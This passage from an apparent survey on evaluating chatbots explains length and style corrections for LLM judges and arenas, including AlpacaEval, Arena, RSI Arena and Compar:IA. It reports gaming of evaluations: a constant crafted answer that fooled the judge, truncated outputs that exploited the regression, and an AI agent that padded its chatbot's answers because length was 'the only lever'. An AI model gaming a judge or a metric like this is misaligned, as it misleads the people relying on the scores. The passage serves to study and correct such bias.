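The best-known correction, from *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), adjusts the judge's verdicts afterwards without changing the judge. They designed it for AlpacaEval, which compares models with a fixed baseline on 805 prompts. The baseline is a November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, and the judge also uses GPT-4 Turbo. For each prompt, the judge gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the raw win rate is the average of these probabilities. AlpacaEval's designers randomised display order from the start but did not correct for length, because people had shown similar biases in their data. Once the test had a public leaderboard, developers could raise their scores by making models wordier.

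Dubois and colleagues ask what the win rate would be if the tested model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They start from a logistic regression, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula with a term for length and a term for the prompt:

log-odds(tested model wins) = (a − b) + φ × tanh(L / s) + (ψₐ − ψ_b) × γ

The strengths of the tested model and the baseline are a and b. L is the length of the tested model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference across prompts. The coefficient φ is the size of the length effect for this pair of models. In the last term, γ is the prompt's difficulty for the baseline, and ψₐ and ψ_b let the two models respond differently to difficulty. Without that term, a model that did badly on a few hard prompts could distort the estimates of model strength and the length effect.

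Dividing by s expresses the length difference in standard deviations. Tanh then maps it to between −1 and 1, because each additional paragraph should matter less than the one before. Being one standard deviation longer than the baseline's answer adds 0.76 × φ to an answer's log-odds. Being two standard deviations longer adds 0.96 × φ, so the second standard deviation adds only about a quarter as much as the first.

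Dubois and colleagues first estimate the difficulty γ of each prompt using all the models on the leaderboard together. They then hold those values fixed and fit the other terms separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change the other models' scores.

Setting L to zero removes the length term. The length-controlled win rate is the average chance of winning across all 805 prompts, computed from the two remaining terms. The length term is also zero when the two answers are equally long, so the baseline still scores 50% against itself. If the two models trade places, their length-controlled win rates still add up to 100%.

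#### From raw to controlled

As an example with made-up numbers, suppose a wordy model slightly weaker than the baseline is compared with it on three of the 805 prompts. Let a − b be −0.20, φ be 1.0 and s be 600 characters, and suppose the regression reproduces the judge's probabilities exactly.

| Extra length (characters) | Prompt term | Length term | Log-odds with length | Chance of winning | Log-odds without length | Controlled chance |
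|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 900 | +0.30 | +0.91 | 1.01 | 73.2% | 0.10 | 52.5% |
| 600 | 0.00 | +0.76 | 0.56 | 63.7% | −0.20 | 45.0% |
| 300 | −0.50 | +0.46 | −0.24 | 44.1% | −0.70 | 33.2% |

In the first row, the extra 900 characters are 1.5 standard deviations, and tanh(1.5) is 0.91. Adding −0.20, 0.91 and 0.30 gives log-odds of 1.01, or a 73.2% chance of winning. Without the length term of 0.91, the log-odds are 0.10 and the chance is 52.5%. Averaged over the three prompts, the raw win rate is 60.3% and the length-controlled win rate is 43.6%, so controlling for length turns the model's apparent win over the baseline into a loss.

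Changes of this size occurred on the real leaderboard in March 2024. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote answers averaging 1,140 characters, compared with the baseline's 2,049. Length control raised its win rate from 15.8% to 30.2% and moved it up 20 places. Snorkel's openly available model, based on Mistral, averaged 2,616 characters, and its win rate fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. Its 19-point lead over GPT-4 disappeared. The largest falls were among openly available models trained on preference feedback, and Dubois and colleagues think some of these had exploited AlpacaEval's bias toward longer answers.

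### Telling a model to be brief or wordy

Dubois and colleagues first tested the correction by giving the same model different instructions. One told it to be as concise as possible while keeping all the necessary information, and another asked for as much detail as possible. A score that measures the model and not its instructions should change little when the instructions change.

| Model | Brief: raw | Brief: controlled | Normal: raw | Normal: controlled | Wordy: raw | Wordy: controlled |
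|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 23.0% | 18.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4% | 21.6% | 15.8% | 30.2% | 23.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |

Length control reduced the spread of GPT-4 Turbo's three scores from 41 points to about 10, and Mixtral's scores then hardly differed. Across the models tested, the standard deviation of the three scores, relative to their size, fell from about 25% to 10%.

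The improvement is uneven. With length control, Claude 2.1's range fell from 15.2 to 12.1 percentage points, and the older GPT-4's fell from 13.8 to 12.2. Percentage points understate the reduction, because the controlled scores lie nearer the steep middle of the logistic curve. But even in log-odds, the range for these two models shrank by only 42%, compared with 78% for GPT-4 Turbo.

Another team also found that the length-controlled win rate still varies with length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) trained a version of Llama 3 8B to write to a requested length, and the model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the length requested. On the March 2024 leaderboard, a 5.5-point range covered second through sixth place.

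Some change in the score may be legitimate, though, because asking for more detail can make an answer better as well as longer, and a good measure should reflect that improvement. This test can show that the length control reduces the reward for wordiness, but not how much the score should still change.

### Agreement with Chatbot Arena

The other main test compares AlpacaEval's ranking with Chatbot Arena's. Across 38 models, controlling for length raised the Spearman correlation between the two rankings from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 means they are identical. This corresponds to a root-mean-square difference of about 3.8 places before and 2.2 after. The improvement was borderline by the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.07). High correlations are also easier to reach on a list that runs from the weak Alpaca 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, since almost any sensible test puts those two in the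 right order.

The deeper problem is that the length-controlled win rate is checked against Arena, whose voters also favoured longer answers. Dubois and colleagues call Arena a "silver standard" and accept that its voters may respond to surface features, and Arena had not yet introduced style control. If both tests reward length, closer agreement between them can't prove that either has stopped rewarding it.

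Suppose the GPT-4 judge adds φ to the log-odds of a longer answer, and arena voters add a smaller amount, λ. Compared with the arena, the raw win rate then rewards length too much by φ − λ, while the controlled win rate, which gives length no reward, rewards it too little by λ. Controlling for length therefore brings the win-rate ranking closer to the arena's if λ is less than half of φ. So the higher correlation is consistent with voters favouring length somewhat and the judge favouring it more than twice as strongly. In that case, a partial correction would have matched the arena better than a full one.

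Full control is still a valid way to compare systems at equal answer lengths, whereas arena votes come from answers of unequal length. The rise to 0.98 is evidence that the judge overvalued length relative to arena voters, but not that length should have zero weight.

### When the regression can't separate length from strength

To estimate φ, the regression needs both long and short answers from the same model, a requirement statisticians call positivity. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for it, and suggests that a violation inflated the length-controlled score of one of the models trained for that paper.

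Suppose a model's answers are on average 2,000 characters longer than the baseline's, with a standard deviation of 500. Nearly all the length differences then lie between two and six standard deviations above zero, where the tanh in the formula ranges only from 0.96 to 1.00. The length term is therefore nearly the same on every prompt, so the regression can estimate the sum of a − b and φ but can barely separate the two. The length-controlled win rate depends on that separation, and for such a model it has to extrapolate to answer lengths the model never produced. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* suggests prompting the model for some longer or shorter answers to fix this. Display order poses the same estimation problem when one model always comes first.

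A developer could also exploit the regression. Dubois and colleagues took GPT-4's outputs and cut almost all of them down to a few characters, keeping only those that were much better than the baseline's answer and about as long. The cut answers lost, and the raw win rate was 3.7%. But because every bad answer was now short, the regression attributed the losses to length and gave a controlled win rate of 25.9%. To limit this, the published version includes a mild penalty on large values of φ, which pushes the regression to attribute losses to the model before attributing them to length. The penalty reduced the controlled win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure, and Dubois and colleagues report that it barely affects honest entries.

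### Length-balanced averages and length-matched baselines

One simpler method, the length-balanced win rate, averages the tested model's win rate on prompts where it wrote more than the baseline with its win rate on prompts where it wrote less. If a model's answers are longer on 795 of 805 prompts, the other ten determine half its score. The length-normalised win rate instead divides the raw score by a function of the average difference in length. It performs well but is not a true win rate, since two models' scores against each other need not add up to 100%.

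| Method | Points gained by cutting answers | Relative spread across brief, normal and wordy | Rank correlation with the arena |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Raw win rate | 0.0 | 26% | 0.94 |
| Length-controlled | 8.5 | 10% | 0.98 |
| Length-normalised | 3.6 | 15% | 0.96 |
| Length-balanced | 40.8 | 15% | 0.95 |

These figures come from Dubois and colleagues. The correlation column has the weakness already described, but the gain from cutting answers doesn't depend on what arena voters like, so it is a stronger argument against length-balanced averages.

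Hu and colleagues avoid the regression by giving the judge answers of similar length. For their version of the test, AdapAlpaca, GPT-4 wrote five baseline answers to each prompt, one for each 200-word band from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words. The test compares a 350-word answer with the baseline answer from the 200–400 band. Hu and colleagues then asked people and the GPT-4 judge to compare three versions of GPT-4's answers with both the ordinary baseline and the length-matched one. One version, called "enhanced", came from a prompt that asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers.

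| GPT-4's answers | People, ordinary baseline | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | People, matched baseline | Judge, matched baseline |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Enhanced | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

Hu and colleagues conclude from this that the length-controlled win rate matches human preference poorly. For concise answers it was 24 points above people's verdicts, while the raw rate was only 5 points above. But those people were comparing answers of different lengths, and the length-controlled win rate is meant to estimate the result if the lengths were equal. It is fairer to compare it with the column in which people saw a matched baseline, where the errors fall to 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points.

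The length-controlled win rate is still seriously wrong for the enhanced answers. At 49.4%, it suggests no improvement, yet people preferred these answers to baseline answers of similar length about 59% of the time. The prompt had made the answers both longer and better, and the regression apparently attributed some of the improvement to length. When the judge compared answers with a length-matched baseline, its win rates were within about one percentage point of the human ones for all three versions.

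Matching needs five baseline answers where AlpacaEval needs one, and the bands are wide enough that a 390-word answer can be compared with a 210-word one. Telling GPT-4 to write to a given length may also make its answers worse, which would raise the win rate of any model compared with them. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* proposes putting the length limit in the prompt. This removes the ambiguity about how long an answer should be, but it tests a somewhat different skill from answering an ordinary question.

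The choice of method affects how much credit a training technique receives. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, tends to make models wordier. Hu and colleagues found that DPO raised the average answer of the largest TÜLU 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, from 184 words to 267. The model's win rate rose by 8.3 points on AlpacaEval and by 7.0 points against length-matched baselines. The three model sizes they tested started from higher scores on the matched test, so log-odds give a better comparison than percentage points. On that scale, matching removed between a third and nearly half of the apparent gain.

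### Constant answers and current use

Controlling for length does not correct a judge's other weaknesses. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* showed this in an extreme form by submitting the same irrelevant text in reply to every prompt and achieving a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%. The regression removed the effect of length as designed, but the text had been crafted to fool the judge, and no length adjustment could fix that. A person reading a handful of the outputs would have caught the problem immediately.

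AlpacaEval nevertheless became a standard target for research on preference training. In *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) reported as their main result that their method raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3 8B from 22.9% to 51.7%. Taken literally, this result means that a small open model overtook GPT-4 Turbo at equal length. But some of the gain may reflect a better fit to the judge's preferences, since Zhao and colleagues used an automatic reward model to choose the preferred answers for training.

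The test was still used in this kind of work two years later. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) calls it a leading benchmark and reports the length-controlled figure because of its correlation with Chatbot Arena. *SP^2DPO* (January 2026) reports both the raw and the controlled win rate. Keeping the baseline and judge fixed makes new results comparable with old ones, which helps when comparing training methods on the same small model. The test is much less useful for ranking the strongest models of late 2026. They would probably beat a baseline from 2023 on nearly every prompt, and when scores approach 100%, a one-point gap amounts to about eight prompts.

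## Formatting, tone and style-controlled ratings

The length-controlled win rate corrects only for length and uses one judge and one baseline. An arena has hundreds of models and many voters, and its answers also differ in headings, bullet points, bold type and warmth. Style control extends the correction to arenas by adding several presentation features to the Bradley–Terry fit.

### The formula

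In LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, the August 2024 post that introduced the method, Li and colleagues counted four things in each answer: its length in tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), its headers, its bold passages and its lists. The last three come from Markdown, the plain-text notation that chat sites turn into headings, bold type and bullet points. For each feature, the fit uses the difference between the two answers divided by their sum:

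(A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count)

The result lies between −1 and 1 and depends only on the ratio of the two counts. The post explains this choice by comparing two pairs of answers that each differ by 20 tokens. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens are about equally long, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens are very different in length. The formula gives 0.02 for the first pair and 0.33 for the second. AlpacaEval's correction would treat the pairs alike because it starts from the raw difference in length. Both methods use a tanh curve, though, since the difference divided by the sum equals the tanh of half the logarithm of the ratio.

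The formula works better for length than for headers. One header against none scores 1, the same as twelve against none. If neither answer has a header, the formula gives zero divided by zero, so the programmer has to choose a value for that case.

The last step is to standardise each feature, which means expressing it in standard deviations across all battles. The full equation is then:

log-odds(A beats B) = a − b + θ₁ × length + θ₂ × headers + θ₃ × bold + θ₄ × lists

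The style coefficients, θ₁ to θ₄, are the same for every model and are estimated together with the model strengths. The adjusted ranking uses only the strengths, so it compares models as if their answers had the same length and formatting.

As with AlpacaEval's regression, the fit can separate the effect of length from model strength because the difference in length between a model's response and its opponent's varies from battle to battle. LMArena's published ranking code accepts other features, so anyone can add them.

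### Reading a coefficient

LMSYS published a length coefficient of 0.249 but said only that the features are normalised, which isn't enough to convert the coefficient to rating points. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to their own votes and specified the scale, with features in standard deviations and coefficients in ordinary log-odds. On that scale, at 174 points per unit, 0.249 is worth 43 points. An answer one standard deviation ahead in relative length would beat an equally good answer 56.2% of the time, which happens to be the same win rate as for the invented friendly ending in the first worked example.

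Doubling an answer's length doesn't necessarily add 43 points, because the gain depends on the standard deviation, which the post doesn't give. If it were 0.35, for example, an answer twice as long as its rival would gain about 41 points, and one ten times as long about 101.

Suppose X beats Y in 60% of their battles, and X's answer is one standard deviation longer every time. The raw ranking would put X 70 points ahead. Subtracting 43 points for length leaves 27, so at equal length X should win about 54% of the time.

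LMSYS also fitted the votes with length alone and with formatting alone:

| Feature | Coefficient, all four features | Rating points | Coefficient, formatting only | Coefficient, length only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Length | 0.249 | 43 | – | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 5 | 0.111 | – |
| Headers | 0.024 | 4 | 0.044 | – |
| Bold | 0.019 | 3 | 0.056 | – |

The estimated effect of lists is more than three times as large when length is left out of the fit. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so without a length term, the list coefficient includes some of the effect of length. The length coefficient could likewise include the effect of something else. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question where the model works through the steps, which makes the answer both longer and more likely to be right. The length coefficient may therefore include some reward for being right.

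### What moved in 2024

The first style-controlled ranking looked quite different from the raw one. The table shows each model's place under each version of the control.

| Model | Raw | Length only | Formatting only | All four | Hard prompts, raw | Hard prompts, all four |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
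| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14 | 7 |

Four of these five models started in sixth place because models whose ratings were too close to separate shared a place. The result was consistent with a suspicion at the time that GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked too high and Claude models too low. With controls for all four features, Llama 3.1 405B stayed sixth overall and rose only one place on hard prompts, although LMSYS also described it as rising substantially.

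How far style control moves a model depends on the coefficients and on how unusual the model's style is. Claude 3 Opus gained two places from the length control and eight from the formatting control, even though length has a much larger coefficient. This is probably partly because the list coefficient captures some of the effect of length. Where many models have similar ratings, a small change in points can also move a model many places, so Grok-2 mini's fall of 12 places may not have been a very large fall in points.

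### Tone

By early 2025, newer models on the site had become noticeably more expressive. In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues tested whether this was winning them votes in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* They asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to label the chatbot's tone in each conversation on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive, ignoring what the user had written and how cheerful or grim the subject was. They then added these labels and a count of emoji to the fit.

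| Tone | Coefficient, with length and formatting | Coefficient, tone and emoji only | Win rate against neutral answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Very positive | 0.029 | 0.042 | 63.7% |
| Positive | 0.015 | 0.026 | 58.6% |
| Neutral | −0.026 | −0.046 | – |
| Negative | −0.043 | −0.052 | 36.1% |
| Very negative | −0.003 | 0.001 | 54.0% |

Voters preferred warmth, but the tone coefficients are small compared with the one for length, which was 0.238 in this fit. Emoji had almost no effect, at −0.004. The coefficient for a "very positive" tone falls by about a third when the fit includes length and formatting, so some of the apparent preference for enthusiasm is due to enthusiastic answers being longer or more heavily formatted. Every answer has exactly one tone, so the five tone coefficients are meaningful only relative to each other. The post doesn't give their scale, so converting them to rating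 points would be a guess.

The effect looks much larger in the raw win rates, which don't control for the model or the length of its answers. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 63.7% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 98 points. If the better models of early 2025 were also more cheerful, very positive answers would have won more often even if tone had no effect.

Oddly, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time and merely negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that requests such as "Roast me" explain this. A person who asks for insults is disappointed by a polite reply and may like a mildly critical one even less. This is plausible, but they didn't break the results down by prompt to check it. They also didn't report how many answers were very negative, and if there were few, the 54% could easily be due to chance.

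If the explanation is right, correcting for tone is a problem. A harsh answer is better when the user has asked for a roast, but the same harshness would be a serious fault in a reply to someone whose dog has just died. The single coefficient for "very negative" averages over both cases, so its near-zero value may combine a large reward in one with a large penalty in the other.

When the fit included tone, emoji, length and formatting, the ratings of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped and that of Claude 3.7 rose. Length and formatting probably account for much of this change, since their coefficients are larger than those for tone and emoji.

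### What Arena adjusts now

Arena's leaderboard has shown style-controlled ratings by default since May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues. The fit behind these ratings also includes the two terms for converted one-model chats.

Arena launched its Search leaderboard on 6 August 2025 and made the ordinary Bradley–Terry model its default 20 days later, after noticing that style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. According to the changelog, this was an interim choice while Arena studied style in search, but the changelog doesn't describe the differences. Citations are one likely cause, because a search answer may be long because it cites more sources, and a reader may value those sources for good reason. Huang and colleagues excluded battles with web search from their ratings because such answers differ in style from ordinary chat.

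The terms for converted chats don't extend to code or images, where Arena has mostly changed which comparisons it groups together or counts. Since February 2026 it has ranked single-page web builds separately from multi-file applications, and it has filtered underspecified prompts out of the text-to-image ranking. Counting headers and bold type would make little sense for a picture or a working web page. A correction there would need features such as colour, detail or animation, and would first require finding out which of them sway voters. When Arena (2026) launched a leaderboard for 3D builds on 24 November 2026, it included an exploratory look at what distinguishes the builds people choose.

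The Agent leaderboard, launched in June 2026, relies less on votes. It ranks models on what happens while they carry out a task, such as whether the user downloads the file, expresses disapproval or has to ask again. This avoids voters' preference for bullet points, but behavioural measures can also be skewed. Until 30 September 2026, the steerability score measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to score, while one that got things right the first time earned nothing. Arena now scores every turn it can judge. It found a similar fault in the score for recovering from failed commands and replaced that measure on 12 October.

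Arena has also become less inclined to treat style as a fault. When it introduced an optional factuality ranking in July 2026, it wrote that rewarding style isn't wrong in itself, since clear communication is part of a chatbot's job. Its main worry is that good presentation hides errors, so for the new ranking it checks for errors directly. Software extracts claims that can be checked on the web, search agents estimate how likely each one is to be true, and the answer with the higher average likelihood wins a "factuality battle". Arena then fits its ratings to both these battles and the usual preference battles, with a default weight of 25% on factuality.

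The comparison averages over an answer's claims, so a long answer isn't penalized for length alone, and an answer with no checkable claims can't lose on factuality. The check therefore catches confident falsehoods but doesn't penalize flattery or padding. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) describes the checking as "very pedantic" and gives this as one reason for a weight well below 100%. This ranking is off unless visitors turn it on.

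### RSI Arena

The most detailed recent estimates come from a much smaller arena. Huang and colleagues had ten AI agents each train a chatbot from the same base model, then asked people at a research conference and online to compare the chatbots without knowing which was which. NVIDIA's chatbot, built from the same base model, served as a reference. In a second stage, each agent received the votes on its chatbot and had three more days to improve it before a new round of voting. The brackets in the table contain 95% intervals. Arena's 2025 figures come from the fit that included tone.

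| Feature | Arena, 2024 | Arena, 2025 | RSI Arena, stage 1 | RSI Arena, stage 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |

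The clearest difference is in lists. Both RSI Arena intervals lie entirely above Arena's figures, so small samples alone are unlikely to explain the difference. An answer one standard deviation ahead on all three formatting features would have gained about 13 points on Arena in 2024, but 89 points in RSI Arena's first stage and 58 in its second.

The length coefficient more than doubled between the stages, from 0.169 to 0.394, but this is weaker evidence of a change in taste because the two fits used only 795 and 1,096 votes. Judging from the published intervals, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.03 to 0.48, which includes zero.

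Standardising also makes coefficients harder to compare between arenas, because each coefficient is the effect of one standard deviation, which is a bigger gap in length where answers vary more. Suppose voters in two arenas respond identically to a given ratio of lengths, but the standard deviation of the length feature is 0.30 in one and 0.45 in the other. A coefficient of 0.249 in the first arena would become 0.374 in the second. Answers in RSI Arena varied greatly in length, so its coefficients might differ from Arena's even if its voters had the same tastes, and a fair comparison also needs the standard deviations.

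#### What the correction did

In the first stage, the longer answer won 72% of the votes that picked a winner. Before the correction, NVIDIA's chatbot led with 1,182 points and the one trained by GPT-6 Astra followed with 1,161. Afterwards, NVIDIA's had 1,094 and the other had 1,095. The gap between the best and worst of the ten agent-trained chatbots shrank from 365 points to 208.

The chatbot trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained 91 points from style control but still came last. Its median answer was 61 tokens, or about 45 words. After seeing the votes, the DeepSeek agent produced a version with a median answer of 508 tokens, which trailed NVIDIA's chatbot by 35 points after style control, down from 207.

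That improvement is unexpected, because style control is supposed to remove the reward for length. The old answers may have been too short to be useful and the new ones may have contained what people needed, in which case the adjusted rating rose because the chatbot got better. The correction may also be too weak for such extreme differences, since it assumes that each step up the length scale is worth the same amount. The votes are consistent with either explanation, or both. Longer answers weren't the only way to get a better rating. The chatbot trained by Step 5 Preview gained 98 points relative to NVIDIA's while its median length barely changed, and Astra's kept its place with much shorter answers.

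Some agents learned to use presentation to win votes. One concluded from its votes that length was "the only lever" and changed its chatbot's instructions and training answers to encourage longer replies. Style control reduces the benefit of this strategy only for the four features it measures, so an unmeasured feature, such as a friendly closing line, keeps its full benefit.

The second stage also included a short extra round between the leading chatbots. NVIDIA's won 39 of 65 battles against Astra's and lost 18, although the final adjusted ratings had Astra's very slightly ahead, 1,061 to 1,054. Some of the extra battles used web search, and the ratings exclude such battles, but both results can be right. The adjusted ratings estimate what would happen if the answers had the same length and formatting. In the real battles, length and formatting differed, and people clearly preferred NVIDIA's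 answers. Someone choosing a chatbot to use unmodified would want the result of the real battles.

### SEAL Showdown

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) describes another arena with its own style control. People use an ordinary chat application, which occasionally asks them to compare their current model's next answer with one from another model. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. If the left and right sides are otherwise alike, the remaining 13% were ties. Counting ties as half a win gives the longer answer a score of about 73%, equivalent to 177 rating points. This raw figure also mixes the effect of length with the quality of the models that write long answers.

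Scale AI's fit has terms for length, Markdown and loading time, as well as for a model's being the one already in use. It uses the plain difference in tokens and in Markdown elements, so 2,000 extra tokens count the same on top of a 100-token answer as on top of a 5,000-token one. Scale AI didn't publish its coefficients, but it did publish the changes in rank:

| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | All controls |
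|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The Gemini models wrote the longest answers and lost the most from the length control. OpenAI's o3 rose four places after correcting for Markdown alone. Scale AI called o3 through OpenAI's API, which doesn't consistently return Markdown, so many of its answers appeared as plain text. The formatting penalty therefore came partly from the test setup, and adding a single instruction asking for Markdown might have raised o3's unadjusted rating too.

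### One coefficient for all users, tasks and years

A pooled coefficient is an average, so it can work well for the whole arena but fail for parts of it. Suppose half the voters add 0.60 to the log-odds of an answer that is one standard deviation longer, and the other half, who prefer brevity, subtract 0.10. A pooled fit would give about 0.25. If both halves judge the same mix of models and prompts, the overall adjusted ranking will be about right.

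Suppose the people who like brevity ask most of the coding questions, and the site applies the pooled coefficient to its coding ranking. A model whose answers are one standard deviation longer than its rivals' already loses 17 points with these voters because of their length. The correction subtracts another 43, so the model is rated about 60 points too low, compared with 17 without the correction.

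The evidence that tasks differ is fairly strong, since Arena stopped applying style control to Search by default for this reason. The evidence that users differ is weaker. RSI Arena's voters, many of them at a conference on language models, rewarded lists far more than Arena's voters did in 2024, but they also saw different models and asked different questions. Scale AI's users had a median age of 31, 89% had been to college, and only 12.4% of their prompts were about coding, so a coefficient estimated from their votes might not suit a site used mainly by programmers or schoolchildren.

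The obvious remedy is to estimate separate coefficients for each task or group of users, but this takes many votes. With only 795 votes, RSI Arena's estimate of the length effect already ranged from −6 to 64 rating points per standard deviation. Arena has over nine million votes on text alone, so it could estimate separate coefficients for its larger categories. A small arena could use Arena's published values instead, but in RSI Arena those would have removed only about a tenth of the estimated effect of lists.

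There is less evidence about change over time. Arena's length coefficient fell only slightly between August 2024 and April 2025, from 0.249 to 0.238, even though the second fit had extra features. This suggests stability, but it covers only eight months and ends before any of today's leading models appeared. Huang and colleagues still used the 2024 values for comparison in late 2026. Readers' tastes may well have changed since then, perhaps because long, heavily formatted answers have become common. To find out, Arena could publish its coefficients each year, fitted only to that year's votes, with the standard deviations.

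## Whether adjusted rankings track ability better

Adding presentation features to a Bradley–Terry fit changes the ranking but does not necessarily improve it. Both rankings come from the same votes, so testing which one tracks ability better requires an outside measure. Zilinskas and colleagues ran such a test on Compar:IA, the French government's arena, in a study dated 30 September 2026. They used 137,293 French-language votes that picked a winner, and ranked the 116 models with at least 100 battles.

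In 11.2% of these battles, the conversation continued after the vote, so counting features over the whole record would have included text the voter had not yet seen. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore reconstructed each answer as it stood at the vote and left out any hidden reasoning.

### Bold text, length and vocabulary

The table shows how much an answer's odds of winning rise when it exceeds the other answer by one standard deviation on a feature. Every estimate accounts for which two models were competing.

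| Feature | Fitted alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language too |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |

The estimates shrink because these features tend to occur together, as lists and length did on Arena. The last column uses slightly fewer votes (127,092) because some answers lacked a language measurement. On those votes, the formatting-only estimate for bold is 20.4%, so adding length and language cuts it by nearly half.

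Vocabulary variety is the share of distinct words in a moving window of 50 words, averaged over the answer. It is almost unrelated to length, and its estimated effect was more stable than most. The estimate was 16.0% when Zilinskas and colleagues used only battles between randomly chosen models, and between 11.7% and 13.3% when they changed the measure or left out common or capitalised words. But it depends heavily on the terms for model strength. Without them, the full fit gives 32.3% for vocabulary variety and 29.1% for bold text, because models that win more often also tend to use more varied vocabulary and more bold text.

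One standard deviation of vocabulary variety corresponds to about 27 points on the rating scale, compared with 18 for bold and 14 for length. The length figure is probably too low, because the fit also includes a cruder vocabulary measure that automatically falls as answers get longer and may absorb part of the length effect. Length also matters much more among shorter answers, where one standard deviation of extra length raised the odds of winning by 44.6%, compared with 6.3% among longer answers.

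These coefficients aren't comparable with Arena's, because Arena used relative differences between answers and Zilinskas and colleagues used plain ones. Their coefficients also vary by task. Bold text helped in eight of the nine task types, all but translation, and code blocks helped in coding tasks but hurt in writing tasks. The task labels came from an untested keyword rule, so these breakdowns are only suggestive.

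### Single-turn and multi-turn conversations

About one vote in nine came after the user had written more than one message. Bold text had a much smaller effect in these multi-turn battles. With only formatting features in the fit, its effect was 30.1% in single-turn battles and 7.4% in multi-turn ones. In the full fit, it was 15.8% and 3.1%, while the effect of vocabulary variety fell only from 16.2% to 13.7%.

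Zilinskas and colleagues hypothesize that bold text helps voters who have little else to go on, and matters less once they have seen how each model handles a correction. But users choose whether to continue a conversation, and those who do may have harder questions or may have found both first answers unsatisfactory. They could therefore respond differently to bold than users who stop after one answer, even if a longer conversation changed nobody's mind.

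Part of the drop in bold's effect may also come from how the study counts bold passages. It adds them up over the whole conversation, so if one model uses six in every answer and its rival uses two, the difference is four after one turn and twelve after three. If voters respond equally in both cases, each extra bold passage will seem to matter less in the longer conversation. Vocabulary variety is an average, so it doesn't accumulate. Length does accumulate, but its effect fell only from 10.9% to 7.7%, so accumulation is unlikely to explain the whole drop in bold's effect.

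### How far models move

Adjusting for formatting alone changes the ratings little, and they correlate at 0.985 with the unadjusted ones. The full adjustment lowers the correlation to 0.931 and moves 36 of the 116 models by ten places or more. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b falls 48 places and Mistral Large 2512 falls 33, while GPT-5.3 rises 43. Even so, the fit reproduces only slightly more individual votes with the full adjustment (64.2%) than with formatting alone (63.5%).

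Compar:IA's public leaderboard has its own control, for length and formatting, which is on by default. Zilinskas and colleagues recorded what happened when they switched it off on 27 July 2026:

| Model | Raw place | Adjusted place |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.3 | 47 | 1 |
| Mistral Medium 2508 | 2 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 27 |

The adjusted list puts GPT-5.3 first instead of 47th, which looks more believable because people already think highly of GPT-5.3. But the same list puts Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite 23 places above the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro.

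### Seven ability benchmarks

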